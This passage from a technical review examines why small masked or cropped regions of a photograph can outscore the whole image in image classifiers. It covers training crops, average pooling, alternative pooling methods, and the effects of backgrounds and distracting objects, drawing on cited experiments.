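| ResNet-50, common later recipe | random resized crop | 8% |

Simonyan and Zisserman used both recipes in the first two rows. Varying the scale has an effect similar to modern random resized cropping, though neither recipe is the same procedure. Fong and colleagues call their network "VGG16", a name shared by several sets of trained weights, so it is uncertain which crops were used to train the network behind the porcupine result.

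Brendel and Bethge describe training BagNets on 224-pixel crops from images scaled to 256 pixels, which rarely isolate a small part. They also mention using the default training script of PyTorch's vision library, which normally applies random resized cropping, so it isn't clear which cropping method they used. The difference matters little for BagNets, which have to classify from small patches however they are trained. For ordinary networks, the best test would be to train the same network with and without small crops and compare the smallest regions it needs to classify an image. Without that test, cropping is a plausible contributing cause, but the size of its effect is unknown.

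### Whether newer networks depend less on parts

Training recipes have changed a great deal since 2019. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) tests the same architecture, ResNet-50, trained with an older and a newer recipe. The test cuts images into square tiles and shuffles them. A 3-by-3 grid has tiles about 75 pixels wide, which leave many object parts intact. A 6-by-6 grid has tiles about 37 pixels wide, which break up most parts. The table shows how much of its accuracy on intact images each network kept on the shuffled ones.

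| | 3 × 3 tiles | 6 × 6 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older recipe | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a modern convolutional network) | 95% | 65% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP (a vision transformer trained with image captions) | 96% | 76% |
| Humans | 97% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues interpret the steep drop in the first row as a sign of strong reliance on local shape, and the smaller drops as a sign that newer training reduces this reliance. The two ResNet-50s share an architecture, so architecture alone doesn't explain the difference. Their training recipes differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cropping or any other single change.

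Shuffling destroys an object's overall shape, so a network that still gives the right answer must be getting it from the fragments. The smaller drops therefore don't show that newer networks need the whole object. The newer ResNet-50 keeps 62% of its accuracy when each fragment covers less than 3% of the image, which suggests it can use small or damaged parts that the older version can't. Newer training may also make networks less sensitive to the artificial edges that the tiles introduce. The sample was 800 images in 16 broad categories, and a ResNet-50 already classified most of the images with high confidence, so the figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

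*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) searches directly for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's top class, using 1,000 ImageNet images and 15 networks. Its program covers parts of the image, ranks pixels by how much they contribute to keeping the class, and then adds them in that order to a blank input until the network predicts the original class again.

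| Family | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5–8% |
| EVA (large vision transformers) | 5–7% |
| ViT | 10–16% |
| ResNet-152 | 13–14% |
| Inception (older convolutional networks) | 23–25% |

The newest and largest networks need the fewest pixels. Kelly and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting, but they acknowledge that the result also depends on how well a network handles the blank fill. An Inception network might rely on an equally small part of the image and still need more pixels because the blank area around that part disturbs the score. The criterion is also weak, because the class only has to rank first, even if its probability is very low. Many of these regions could therefore score far below the full image.

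*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, keeping the best 10% of the pixels and filling in the rest by noisy interpolation. The labelled class then averaged a probability of 74% in the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 76% in DeiT-III, a similar transformer with a newer training recipe. When the pixels were chosen in nine other ways, the averages were between 14% and 59%, and extremal perturbations gave only 24% and 26%. As with the VGG images, how concentrated the evidence appears depends heavily on the search method.

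Their search looks for a mask whose output is as close as possible to the output for the full image, so a region that scores well above the full image counts as an error, just like one that scores well below. The method is therefore good at finding sufficient regions, but it isn't suited to finding regions that score higher than the full image.

Trędowicz and colleagues also compared the regions chosen for a small vision transformer and a small ConvNeXt. The two regions overlapped on only about 13% of the total area they covered. Repeated searches on the same network gave about 60%, so randomness in the search explains little of the disagreement. Kelly and colleagues also found low overlap between architectures. Which part carries the evidence therefore depends on the network as well as the object, and a photograph usually has several parts that could provide enough evidence.

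The transformer architecture alone doesn't seem to make a network better at putting an object together from pieces. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found an average accuracy on fragmented objects of 32.5% for convolutional networks and 31.2% for vision transformers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The work from 2025 and 2026 gives no reason to think that small parts are no longer enough for a network to classify an object. Training and architecture change which parts a network uses and how accurate it remains when they are damaged.

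### A score as high, but not higher

If a small part of an image contains nearly all the evidence for a class, that part can score about as high as the whole image. It can score higher only if the rest of the image lowers the score, like the negative tiles in the earlier four-tile example. Neither a distinctive part nor training on crops makes the rest of the image lower the score. Concentrated evidence can therefore explain why 15% of the porcupine photograph is nearly enough, but not why the score falls when the other 85% is added back.

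## How averaging over the image weakens a small object's score

Many classifiers compute a class score by averaging over the whole picture, so an object that fills 4% of the picture has about 4% of the influence. Hiding the other 96% raises the object's score only under a particular condition, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### The class score as an average

Suppose the feature grid has $N$ positions (49 in a ResNet), and let $h_i$ be the list of features at position $i$. Global average pooling replaces the grid with a single list,

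$$\bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i,$$

and the final layer computes the score of class $c$ from it, using a list of weights $\theta_c$ and a constant $b_c$:

$$s_c = \theta_c\cdot\bar h + b_c.$$

Because this layer is linear, the network would get the same number if it applied the layer to each position first and averaged afterwards:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\theta_c\cdot h_i + b_c\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{c,i}.$$

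$s_{c,i}$ is the local class score at position $i$. An ordinary ResNet doesn't compute it, but you can get it from a trained ResNet by skipping the averaging step. The equation is exact for every network that goes straight from averaging to a linear layer, as EfficientNet does. ConvNeXt first rescales the averaged features by an amount that depends on the image, so its class score isn't exactly the mean of its local class scores. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists Swin, a vision transformer, among the networks that also use averaging.

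This doesn't guarantee that the local class scores mean anything. Training compares only the average with the label, and many different sets of 49 numbers have the same average. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) tested what networks learn in this situation, using artificial pictures that each contained three to five geometric figures from 20 classes. The training label named just one of the figures, chosen at random. A ResNet-18 matched the label about 26% of the time, the best possible result with labels chosen this way. But in 94% of the grid cells that contained a figure, the highest local class score was for a figure in that cell. So a network can learn what is where from labels that only describe the whole picture. A small vision transformer reached 63% on the same measure, which Karjauv attributes to a light training recipe.

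### When hiding the background raises the average

Take a 7-by-7 grid in which two cells cover the object and score 30 for its class. The other 47 cells cover background and score −0.5. The full-image score is

$$\frac{2\times 30 + 47\times(-0.5)}{49} = 0.74.$$

Suppose a mask keeps the object and replaces everything else with a fill. Assume for now that the two object cells still score 30. If each filled cell scores 0 for the class, the class score rises to 60/49, or 1.22. If each scores −1, the class score falls to 13/49, or 0.27.

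In each case the two object cells contribute 60, and the network divides by 49. Masking in place doesn't remove any positions from the grid, so the object is as diluted as before, and dilution alone can't make the masked image score higher than the whole one. The score rises only if the fill scores higher for the class than the background it replaces. This can happen even if the fill looks nothing like the object and still counts against the class.

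Cropping without enlargement leaves fewer cells to average over. If the crop has a 3-by-3 grid with the same two object cells and seven background cells, the score is 56.5/9, or 6.28. Cropping with enlargement keeps 49 cells but spreads the object over more of them, whereas a mask changes neither the number of cells nor how many the object covers.

In a real network the object cells won't stay at exactly 30, because their receptive fields reach into the fill. Let $R$ be the retained cells and $B$ the replaced ones, and let $s'_{c,i}$ be the local class scores after masking. The class score then changes by

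$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i\in B}(s'_{c,i}-s_{c,i}) + \sum_{i\in R}(s'_{c,i}-s_{c,i})\right].$$

The first sum compares the fill with the background, and the second adds up the changes inside the retained region. There is an excess exactly when their total is positive. With the fill that scores 0, the first sum is 23.5, so the excess disappears if both object cells fall from 30 to 18. With the fill that scores −1, the first sum is −23.5, so both object cells would have to rise to about 42 to produce an excess.

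Averaging still affects how large an excess looks relative to the score. The fill that scores 0 raises the two-cell object's score from 0.74 to 1.22. If the object filled 40 cells and only nine were background, the same fill would raise the score from 24.40 to 24.49. A background that scores slightly worse than the fill can therefore make a large difference to a small object's score but hardly any to a large one's.

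### Correct cells in wrongly classified images

To find out how much correct local evidence real networks contain, Karjauv recorded which class ranked first in each cell of the 7-by-7 grids of five pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Karjauv counted a cell as foreground if it overlapped any of ImageNet's bounding boxes, which are rectangles that people drew around the labelled objects.

| Network | Accuracy on whole images | Images with the labelled class first in some foreground cell | Foreground cells with the labelled class first |
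|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4% | 93.7% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 94.3% | 33.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7% | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| Swin | 83.1% | 94.2% | 75.2% |
| MaxViT (convolutions and attention) | 84.7% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

For every network, the labelled class ranks first in at least one foreground cell in over 90% of the images. The gap between the first two columns for ResNet-50 means that at least 14% of the images contain such a cell even though the network misclassifies the whole image.

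The gap is wider on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 classifies only 7.2% of them correctly, but the correct class ranks first in at least one grid cell for 38.9% of them. For MaxViT, the figures are 23.3% and 56.9%. Karjauv concludes that many of these failures arise when the network averages over positions, while the grid still contains evidence for the correct class.

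One correct cell is a lenient standard, however, because each image has 49 chances to meet it. If every cell had an independent 1% chance of naming the right class by accident, 39% of the images would contain at least one correct cell, the same share as with ResNet-50. Pure guessing among 1,000 classes would give only about 5%, and neighbouring cells aren't independent, so this doesn't mean the result is luck. But these networks have no "background" class, so they have to assign even a patch of empty sky to one of the 1,000 classes, and nobody knows how often that class happens to be the right one.

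ImageNet-A also has no bounding boxes, so the correct cell may not be on the object. When Karjauv completely covered the object in ordinary ImageNet images, ResNet-50 still ranked the labelled class first in at least one background cell in 28.7% of the images. Some of the correct cells on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect the surroundings. Picking out the correct cell also requires the label, which the network doesn't have. The 38.9% is closer to an upper limit on what a better way of combining the cells could recover than to an estimate of what is lost by averaging.

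Karjauv also did the reverse, covering everything outside the boxes, which is relevant to the second sum in the condition for an excess. The share of foreground cells where the labelled class ranked first fell from 33.7% to 33.5% in ResNet-50 and changed by less than two percentage points in the other networks. Cells on the object therefore seem fairly stable when their surroundings are covered. This is only a rough check, because a class's local score can change by several points while the class stays in first place.

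### Object evidence in background cells

The example assumed that background cells contain no information about the object. In a transformer they often contain some, because attention passes information between parts of the image. With the object visible, the labelled class ranked first in at least one background cell in 89.2% of the images for Swin and 90.3% for MaxViT, compared with 34.5% for ResNet-50. When Karjauv covered the object, the figures for Swin and MaxViT fell to 35.8% and 37.9%, so most of the evidence in their background cells must have come from the object. ResNet-50's figure fell by only about six points. In a few classes, such as "garden spider", covering the object increased ResNet-50's figure, possibly because of the mask itself.

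Swin still averages its local class scores, but a small object's score no longer depends only on the few cells it occupies. If attention raised the 47 background cells in the example from −0.5 to 5, the full-image score would be 6.02 instead of 0.74. Replacing the background could then easily lower the score, depending on how much object evidence the filled cells picked up through attention.

The same spread occurs in transformers that use a classification token. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the patch in each image whose features were most similar to the network's summary of the whole image. This patch lay inside the object's bounding box in 68.4% of images for a ResNet, but in only 42.7% for a vision transformer.

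They then hid the patches that were most similar to the summary, many of which were background. Even with more than half of the patches hidden, the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B/16 didn't fall, and in one setting it rose by 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy dropped steeply when they hid the least similar patches instead. Shi and colleagues chose the patches without using the label or searching for a high class score, so the small gain doesn't come from an optimiser trying many masks. But the gain is in accuracy, so we can't tell from it how many images had a higher class score.

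Global average pooling may encourage this spread during training. Differentiating the class score with respect to the features at one position gives

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h_i} = \frac{\theta_c}{N},$$

which is the same for every position. The label "porcupine" thus pushes the features of a patch of sky towards "porcupine" as hard as those of the animal. In a transformer, the patch of sky can respond to that push by collecting information from the animal through attention. *Beyond Classification* (2026) uses a simplified transformer to argue that training settles into this solution easily, because background patches look much the same from one image to the next and so give a steadier signal than the object. The model assumes that background patches hardly vary at all, which is not true of photographs.

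Experiments support the role of attention. When Shi and colleagues limited attention to small windows in every layer of a small transformer, the most similar patch fell inside the bounding box in 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%. Accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the network also lost something useful. Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, tried a milder change that lets attention entirely drop weak connections. The patch features marked out objects better, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 70%. This suggests that a transformer can do without some of the spread, but Su tested only one small network and didn't measure class scores.

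### Why VGG16 needs a different explanation

The porcupine result came from VGG16, which doesn't use global average pooling. Its max pooling keeps only the largest of neighbouring values, so weak neighbours can't dilute a strong response. Its fully connected layers weight each grid position separately, and between those layers the network sets negative values to zero. The class score is therefore not a mean of local class scores, so averaging can't explain the porcupine result.

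The linear final layer of a ResNet affects how often the labelled class comes first in a single cell. Karjauv trained two versions of ResNet-18, one with the usual final layer and one with three layers in its place. Their accuracy on whole images was about the same, at 70.5% and 71.4%, but the labelled class came first in 52.8% of foreground cells in the usual version and only 16.3% in the other. This may be because the extra layers rely on combinations of cues from several positions, which no single cell contains.

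Such combinations could produce an excess in VGG16. Suppose one unit in its first fully connected layer receives +10 from the porcupine and −3 from the surroundings, and blurring either part reduces that part's contribution to 0.

| What is sharp | Input to the unit | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Porcupine and surroundings | 7 | 7 |
| Porcupine only | 10 | 10 |
| Surroundings only | −3 | 0 |
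| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If a higher output from this unit raises the "porcupine" score, hiding the surroundings will also raise the score. But the surroundings alone give the same result as a completely blurred image, because the network has set the −3 to zero. The porcupine curves from Fong and colleagues have the same pattern. The unit is invented, so the example shows only that VGG16's layers can produce this pattern.

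An exactly additive network couldn't produce this pattern. Brendel and Bethge found roughly additive effects in VGG16, but they always hid about a quarter of the image, in scattered squares filled with their average colour. A mask that blurs 85% of the photograph is a much larger change. Brendel and Bethge also measured the correlation between the separate and joint effects, which can be high even if the separate effects don't add up exactly to the joint effect.

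### Objects that fill less than 1% of the image

Dilution has a clearer effect on what a network can learn. In *Needles in Haystacks*, Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) trained networks to decide whether an image contained a handwritten 3. The digit was always 28 by 28 pixels, but they enlarged the canvas from 64 to 1,024 pixels across, which reduced the digit's share of the image area (the object-to-image ratio) from 19.1% to 0.075%. Other digits were scattered across the canvas as distractors.

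With about 11,000 training pictures, the best networks were reasonably accurate on the digit task only at ratios above roughly 0.3%. Pawlowski and colleagues also tried six training sets of 1,400 to 22,552 pictures for this task. Larger sets gave better results, especially for small objects, and the number of pictures needed for a given accuracy rose rapidly as the ratio fell. In a second task, finding breast cancer metastases in microscope images, the limit was about 1%, but this may partly reflect a lack of data, because the training sets had only 20 to 235 distinct tumour areas.

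When the digit was very small, many of the networks couldn't fit their training pictures, although they could memorise the same number of pictures of random noise. Max pooling was the most reliable method for the smallest digits, while all the pooling methods did about equally well at the larger ratios. Averaging divides the training signal among all positions, so very little of it reaches the few that cover the digit. Max pooling sends the signal for each feature to the single position where that feature is largest. For the smallest tumours, however, averaging and attention worked best.

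The digit experiment doesn't isolate dilution, because Pawlowski and colleagues also varied the number of distractors. To keep the density of digits constant, they used two at the largest ratio and 400 at the smallest. With 400 other digits in the image, the network has many more chances to mistake one of them for a 3. Most ImageNet objects also fill much more of the image, at least 1% by Pawlowski and colleagues' count, so difficulties in learning from tiny objects are unlikely to explain most of the excesses on ImageNet.

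### Other ways to combine the positions

Max pooling, top-k pooling and attention pooling all give the strongest positions more influence than averaging does. Max pooling takes the largest value, and top-k pooling averages the $k$ highest-ranked positions. Attention pooling computes a weight $a_i$ for each position from its content, with the weights adding up to one, so that with a linear final layer the class score becomes

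$$s_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, s_{c,i}.$$

The table shows the result of applying each method to the local class scores from the earlier example. The attention result assumes a weight of 0.4 for each of the two object cells and a total of 0.2 for the other 47 cells.

| Pooling | Full image | Fill that scores 0 | Fill that scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| Top-k, with k = 5 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
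| Attention | 23.9 | 24.0 | 23.8 |
| Max | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The fill can change the score less when a method relies less on the background. In a trained network, the fill would also change the attention weights, and the object cells wouldn't stay at 30. Most networks pool the features before computing class scores. This makes no difference for the mean, but max pooling then takes the maximum of each feature separately, often from different positions.

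Relying on a few positions is also risky, because a single misleading cell can decide the answer. In *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, Brothers (2025) analyses this trade-off for inputs where some positions carry relevant information and the rest are noise. The best pooling gives equal weight to the relevant positions and none to the others. The mean achieves this when every position is relevant, and max pooling does so only when a single relevant position has the largest value of every feature. Attention can come close for any share of relevant positions, if it can distinguish them from the noise.

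In an artificial task with 128 positions, attention pooling had roughly a tenth of the other methods' error when between 3 and 25% of the positions were relevant. The differences on photographs were much smaller. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a vision transformer reached 61.2% accuracy with attention pooling, 60.6% with max pooling, 59.6% with the mean and 55.6% with the classification token. Brothers used images of 32 by 32 pixels with the object usually in the centre, so the results could differ for small objects in cluttered scenes.

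Shi and colleagues compared pooling methods on ImageNet, using a vision transformer with 49 patches. Its accuracy was 64.3% with the mean and 64.8% with a version of top-k pooling that selects seven patches for each feature. The selection favours patches with stable features, not those with the highest class scores. Selecting all 49 patches should be the same as taking the mean, but it gave 64.9%, so differences of about half a point are probably noise. Attention pooling reached only 59.1%, so its advantage on CIFAR-100 doesn't hold for every network.

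Pooling had a much larger effect on where the network's evidence was in the image. The transformer located the object correctly in 32.1% of images in one test set with seven patches per feature, and in 15.3% with the mean. In a transformer trained on images and captions, selecting half of the patches gave an ImageNet accuracy of 56.2%, compared with 55.8% for attention and 53.1% for max pooling.

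*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes global average pooling as standard in convolutional networks, while CLIP, SigLIP and other models trained on images and text use forms of attention pooling. The comparisons measured accuracy and localisation, which don't show whether a small region outscores the full image. A direct test would be to train the same network once with mean pooling and once with max or top-k pooling, then apply the same masks to both. If averaging increases how much the retained region outscores the full image, that gap should be smaller in the second network.

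## How background and other objects lower a class's score

Averaging alone can't make a part score higher than the whole image, but the background may explain the difference. It may be evidence against the class, so that hiding it raises the class score. It may instead support another class, and hiding it may then raise only the original class's probability, not its score.

### How a background comes to count against a class

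Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure how much a visual cue $q$, such as the background, supports a class $c$ by removing it and recording the fall in the class score:

$$\Delta_q(x) = s_c(x) - s_c(x^{\setminus q}).$$

Here $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same image without the cue. The cue supports the class if $\Delta_q$ is positive and is evidence against it if $\Delta_q$ is negative. If $q$ is everything outside a retained region, $\Delta_q$ is negative exactly when the region alone scores higher for the class than the whole image does.

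Ordinary training can create such negative evidence. The cross-entropy loss pushes the labelled class up, and it pushes every other class $k$ down with a pressure equal to that class's probability:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k \quad (k \ne c).$$

Suppose a network gives a training photograph of a beaver beside a pond 70% for "beaver", 25% for "porcupine" and 5% for everything else. Training then pushes the "beaver" score up with a strength of 0.30 and the "porcupine" score down with a strength of 0.25. Because the pond is in the photograph, features that respond to water can become evidence for "beaver" and against "porcupine". A photograph of a fire engine does little to turn its background into evidence against "porcupine", because the network already gives "porcupine" almost no probability there.

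If this is right, the backgrounds that lower a class's score should mostly be the usual settings of classes that the network confuses with it. The same training step also raises the competing class's score, so a background that lowers one score will often raise the other.

*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) describes maps that show which regions of an image support a prediction and which count against it. Removing the regions marked as counting against the prediction made the classifier more confident. Confidence is a probability, though, so those regions may have lowered it by supporting another class.

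### The class score can fall while the probability rises

The photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard. The class scores below are invented, and all classes other than these two have negligible scores.

| Input | "Computer mouse" score | "Keyboard" score | Probability of "computer mouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 8 | 9 | 0.27 |
| Keyboard hidden | 7 | 2 | 0.99 |
| A different mask | 10 | 12 | 0.12 |

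As in the earlier beaver example, hiding the rival object raises the class's probability even though its score falls. The score for "computer mouse" drops by one point here, perhaps because keyboards usually lie next to mice and so also raise that class's score. In the last row, the class score rises but the probability falls.

The log-odds of the class separate the two effects:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = s_c - \log\sum_{k\ne c} e^{s_k}.$$

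Removing the keyboard raises the log-odds from −1 to 5 because the rival's score falls by 7 while the target's falls by only 1. A report that part of an image scores higher than the whole is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say whether they measured the class score or the probability, and ideally they would give both.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* reports that a ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a washbasin a probability of 0.6 for the right class. A small part of the photograph, with every other pixel set to 0, was enough for the right answer, but with a probability of only 0.04. A much larger part, masked in the same way, had a probability of 0.757. To bring the probability back down to 0.6, the search program had to add pixels until 82% of the image was restored. The network also classified these added pixels as a washbasin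 on their own, so pixels that support the right class can still lower its probability when added to others.

A competing class seems to have lowered the whole image's score for "washbasin". When the researchers hid the region that scored 0.757, the network classified the rest of the image as "toilet seat". But the log-odds of "washbasin" rose by only about 0.7, and without the class scores we can't tell how much of that rise came from a change in the "washbasin" score and how much from changes in other classes' scores. The program had also deliberately added the pixels it ranked as least important for "washbasin", so this one photograph doesn't show how common such cases are.

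### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", with 5,045 training and 450 test images each. They outlined the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. For some background-only images, they covered the object's whole bounding box rather than just its outlined shape.

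The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50s on the altered test images, where random guessing would give 11%. One was trained on the set just described, and the other on a set about four times as large.

| What the network received | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% |
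| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Background with a black silhouette of the object | 42.2% | 55.8% |
| Background with more background pasted over the object | 40.5% | 43.6% |
| Background with a black rectangle over the object | 32.9% | 34.0% |

Accuracy with a plain black background falls between accuracy with a matching background and accuracy with a random one. For the network with less training data, accuracy is about 11 points higher with a matching background than with black, and about 10 points lower with a random one. Replacing a random background with black therefore raises accuracy on average, while replacing a matching one lowers it. Photographs usually have matching backgrounds, so removing them lowers average accuracy.

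The images in the background-only rows still contain information about the object, because a black silhouette shows its shape. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) raises the same problem for networks that tell individual jaguars apart, and fills the silhouette with generated scenery instead.

Xiao and colleagues also found that for about 3% of the test images (roughly 120 of 4,050), the network with less training data classified the object correctly on a random background but misclassified the original photograph, giving it the same wrong class it gave the background alone. These photographs made up about a fifth of this network's mistakes. Their backgrounds could easily belong to another class.

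The 3% covers only backgrounds that change the answer, so it isn't an estimate of how often a small region outscores the whole image. Many other backgrounds could lower the right class's score without changing the answer. Because the test uses nine broad classes, it also misses backgrounds that turn one dog breed into another. On the other hand, each object appeared on one random background, and some of those backgrounds may have helped it by luck.

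Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. A single insect background made the network classify as many as 52% of the objects from other classes as "insect". These worst cases show how strongly a background can support a rival class, but they are little evidence of how much an object's normal background does so.

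### The same objects on grey

A larger experiment supports the comparison with a plain background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted animals and vehicles onto eight kinds of background and compared each result with the same object on flat grey. Each classifier chose among eight labels: car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train. The table shows some of the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for 20 ImageNet classifiers.

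| Object | Sky | Clouds | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −1.3 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −8.0 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Overall accuracy across the 64 combinations of object and background was about 11 points lower than on a grey background. This is close to the 10-point gap between random and black backgrounds in the earlier experiment. Six combinations had higher accuracy than grey, by at most 1.3 points, and none did so reliably.

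An unusual setting explains only part of the effect. The sea appears in only 2% of the truck photographs in Li's source collection, but buildings appear in 37% of the airplane photographs and were still the worst background for airplanes. The limited choice of labels may be responsible, since a building could easily push the classifier towards "bus" or "train". This would fit the idea that a background lowers a class's score most when it often appears with a competing class.

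Even Li's sky backgrounds didn't help with airplanes, although matching backgrounds worked better than black ones in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Li used squares of nearly pure sky, grass or wall. Xiao and colleagues used whole scenes, which could include a runway or a hangar and so probably contained more information about the class than a patch of sky.

The combinations of object and background that lower accuracy are partly the same across classifiers. Li used 20 classifiers to find the worst way of assigning each object its own background, then tested that arrangement on other classifiers and new photographs. Simply pasting objects onto backgrounds barely changed the accuracy of 14 of these other classifiers. Those 14 averaged 43.7% accuracy with the worst arrangement, compared with 50.3% with random ones.

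### Masking distracting objects

In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) looked for harmful regions in ordinary photographs, whose presence can't be established from pasted scenes. They used photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. For each one, they found the convolution filters to which the loss was unusually sensitive, and then the pixels that affected those filters most. They masked the most important of these pixels but left everything inside the target object's bounding box unchanged.

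On average, the probability of the correct class rose and that of the wrong class fell, both with $p < 0.05$. Masking the same number of random pixels outside the box did not significantly change either probability ($p = 0.854$ and $p = 0.695$), so the gain depended on which parts of the background were hidden, not just on how much.

The test is less decisive than the difference between the $p$-values suggests. Levin and colleagues don't report how large the average gain was. They also found the pixels using the loss, which depends on the correct label, so their method, unlike the random mask, favours pixels that matter to the mistake. The random pixels are probably also scattered, so they would seldom hide a whole object. Masking random patches of the same shape as the important regions would have been a better control.

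The network had also misclassified every image in the test, so it already gave another class a higher probability than the correct one. Masking is most likely to raise the correct class's probability in such cases. The result can't be applied to the porcupine, where the class score was measured instead of the probability.

One example is an image of a great white shark near a seal and a boat, which the network labelled "killer whale". Hiding the seal made that label less likely but didn't change it. Hiding the most important regions, which included parts of both the seal and the boat, changed the label to "great white shark". Hiding a person or an unimportant stretch of water made the mistake worse.

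They then pasted the seal and the boat into 40 other shark photographs, and the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. ImageNet's killer whales often appear near similar man-made structures, so the network may have learned that combination as a sign of the class. An object can therefore raise a rival class's score even if the classifier has no label for that object.

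The distracting region can even be part of the target object. In some photographs, masking a dog's ears led the network to identify the breed correctly, and masking a ray's spots helped it identify the type of ray. A small region could therefore score higher than the whole object if it leaves out a part that looks like another class.

### When the background helps

Hiding the background usually causes more errors than it corrects. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the network classified about 35% of the test images correctly in full but got them wrong once the object was on a random background. The original background was misleading in only 3%. The 35% somewhat overstates how many images need their background, because a random background can also mislead the network. With the object on black, the net loss in accuracy was 23 points, compared with 32 on random backgrounds.

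Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy was lower with a blurred background than with a matching one, but higher than with a black one, since the blur still carries some information about the class. The blur in the porcupine experiment may also have kept some of this information, though it could still have removed details that supported other classes.

*Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar loss for 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet images. Replacing the background with white or a texture lowered their accuracy. On VOC12, another collection of photographs, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textured ones. As with Li's foreign scenes, a background full of irrelevant detail lowered accuracy more than a plain one.

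The researchers had left out images in which the object covered less than 5% of the area, such as some photographs of ping-pong balls. Most networks misclassified these images when given only the object, but classified them correctly when the object was hidden. A retained region that contains only a tiny object will therefore often score lower than the full image, because the network relies mostly on the surroundings.

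*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives examples in which cropping an image to the object made CLIP's prediction wrong and others in which it corrected it. CLIP labelled one full photograph "car" with 80% confidence, but labelled a tight crop of the car "plug". In another full photograph, it mistook an apple for a tennis ball with 89% confidence, but labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence. Cropping also enlarges the object, so the background may not account for the whole difference.

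Object crops gave better results than full images on the part of CounterAnimal that shows animals in rare settings, but worse results on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Cropping therefore helps when the setting is unusual. For example, a cheetah in snow is easy to confuse with a snow leopard. The full image works better when the habitat is typical, especially if the object is blurred, partly hidden or very small. In one photograph, a dog is almost impossible to identify without its owners.

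When a photograph contains objects from several classes, hiding a second object should often raise the probability of the labelled class, because it lowers the score of a competing class. The labelled class's own score may still fall if the two objects usually appear together, as a mouse and a keyboard do. Photographs with several objects are common in ImageNet, so reduced competition could account for many gains in probability even if the labelled class's score never rose.

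A background's effect also depends on what the network learned about backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects with random backgrounds, so it couldn't learn which scenes go with which class. Hiding the background slightly helped this network, whose accuracy was 73.2% on the original photographs and 74.9% on the same objects against black.

### Whether newer networks rely less on the background

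Better networks get more information from the background but lose less accuracy when it changes. In Sehwag and colleagues' comparison, accuracy with the object hidden rose from 0.9% for a ResNet-18 to 5.9% for a much larger network trained on about a billion images, while the drop in accuracy from replacing the background shrank. Xiao and colleagues saw the same two trends.

Li's measurements suggest that the second trend has continued. The hardest arrangement of backgrounds lowered accuracy most in the least accurate classifiers. The drop was 7.2 points in the 15 classifiers trained on ImageNet alone and 4.6 points in the five also trained on other data. With only five networks in the latter group, other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. Still, masking misleading backgrounds probably produces fewer large gains in the best current networks than in VGG16.

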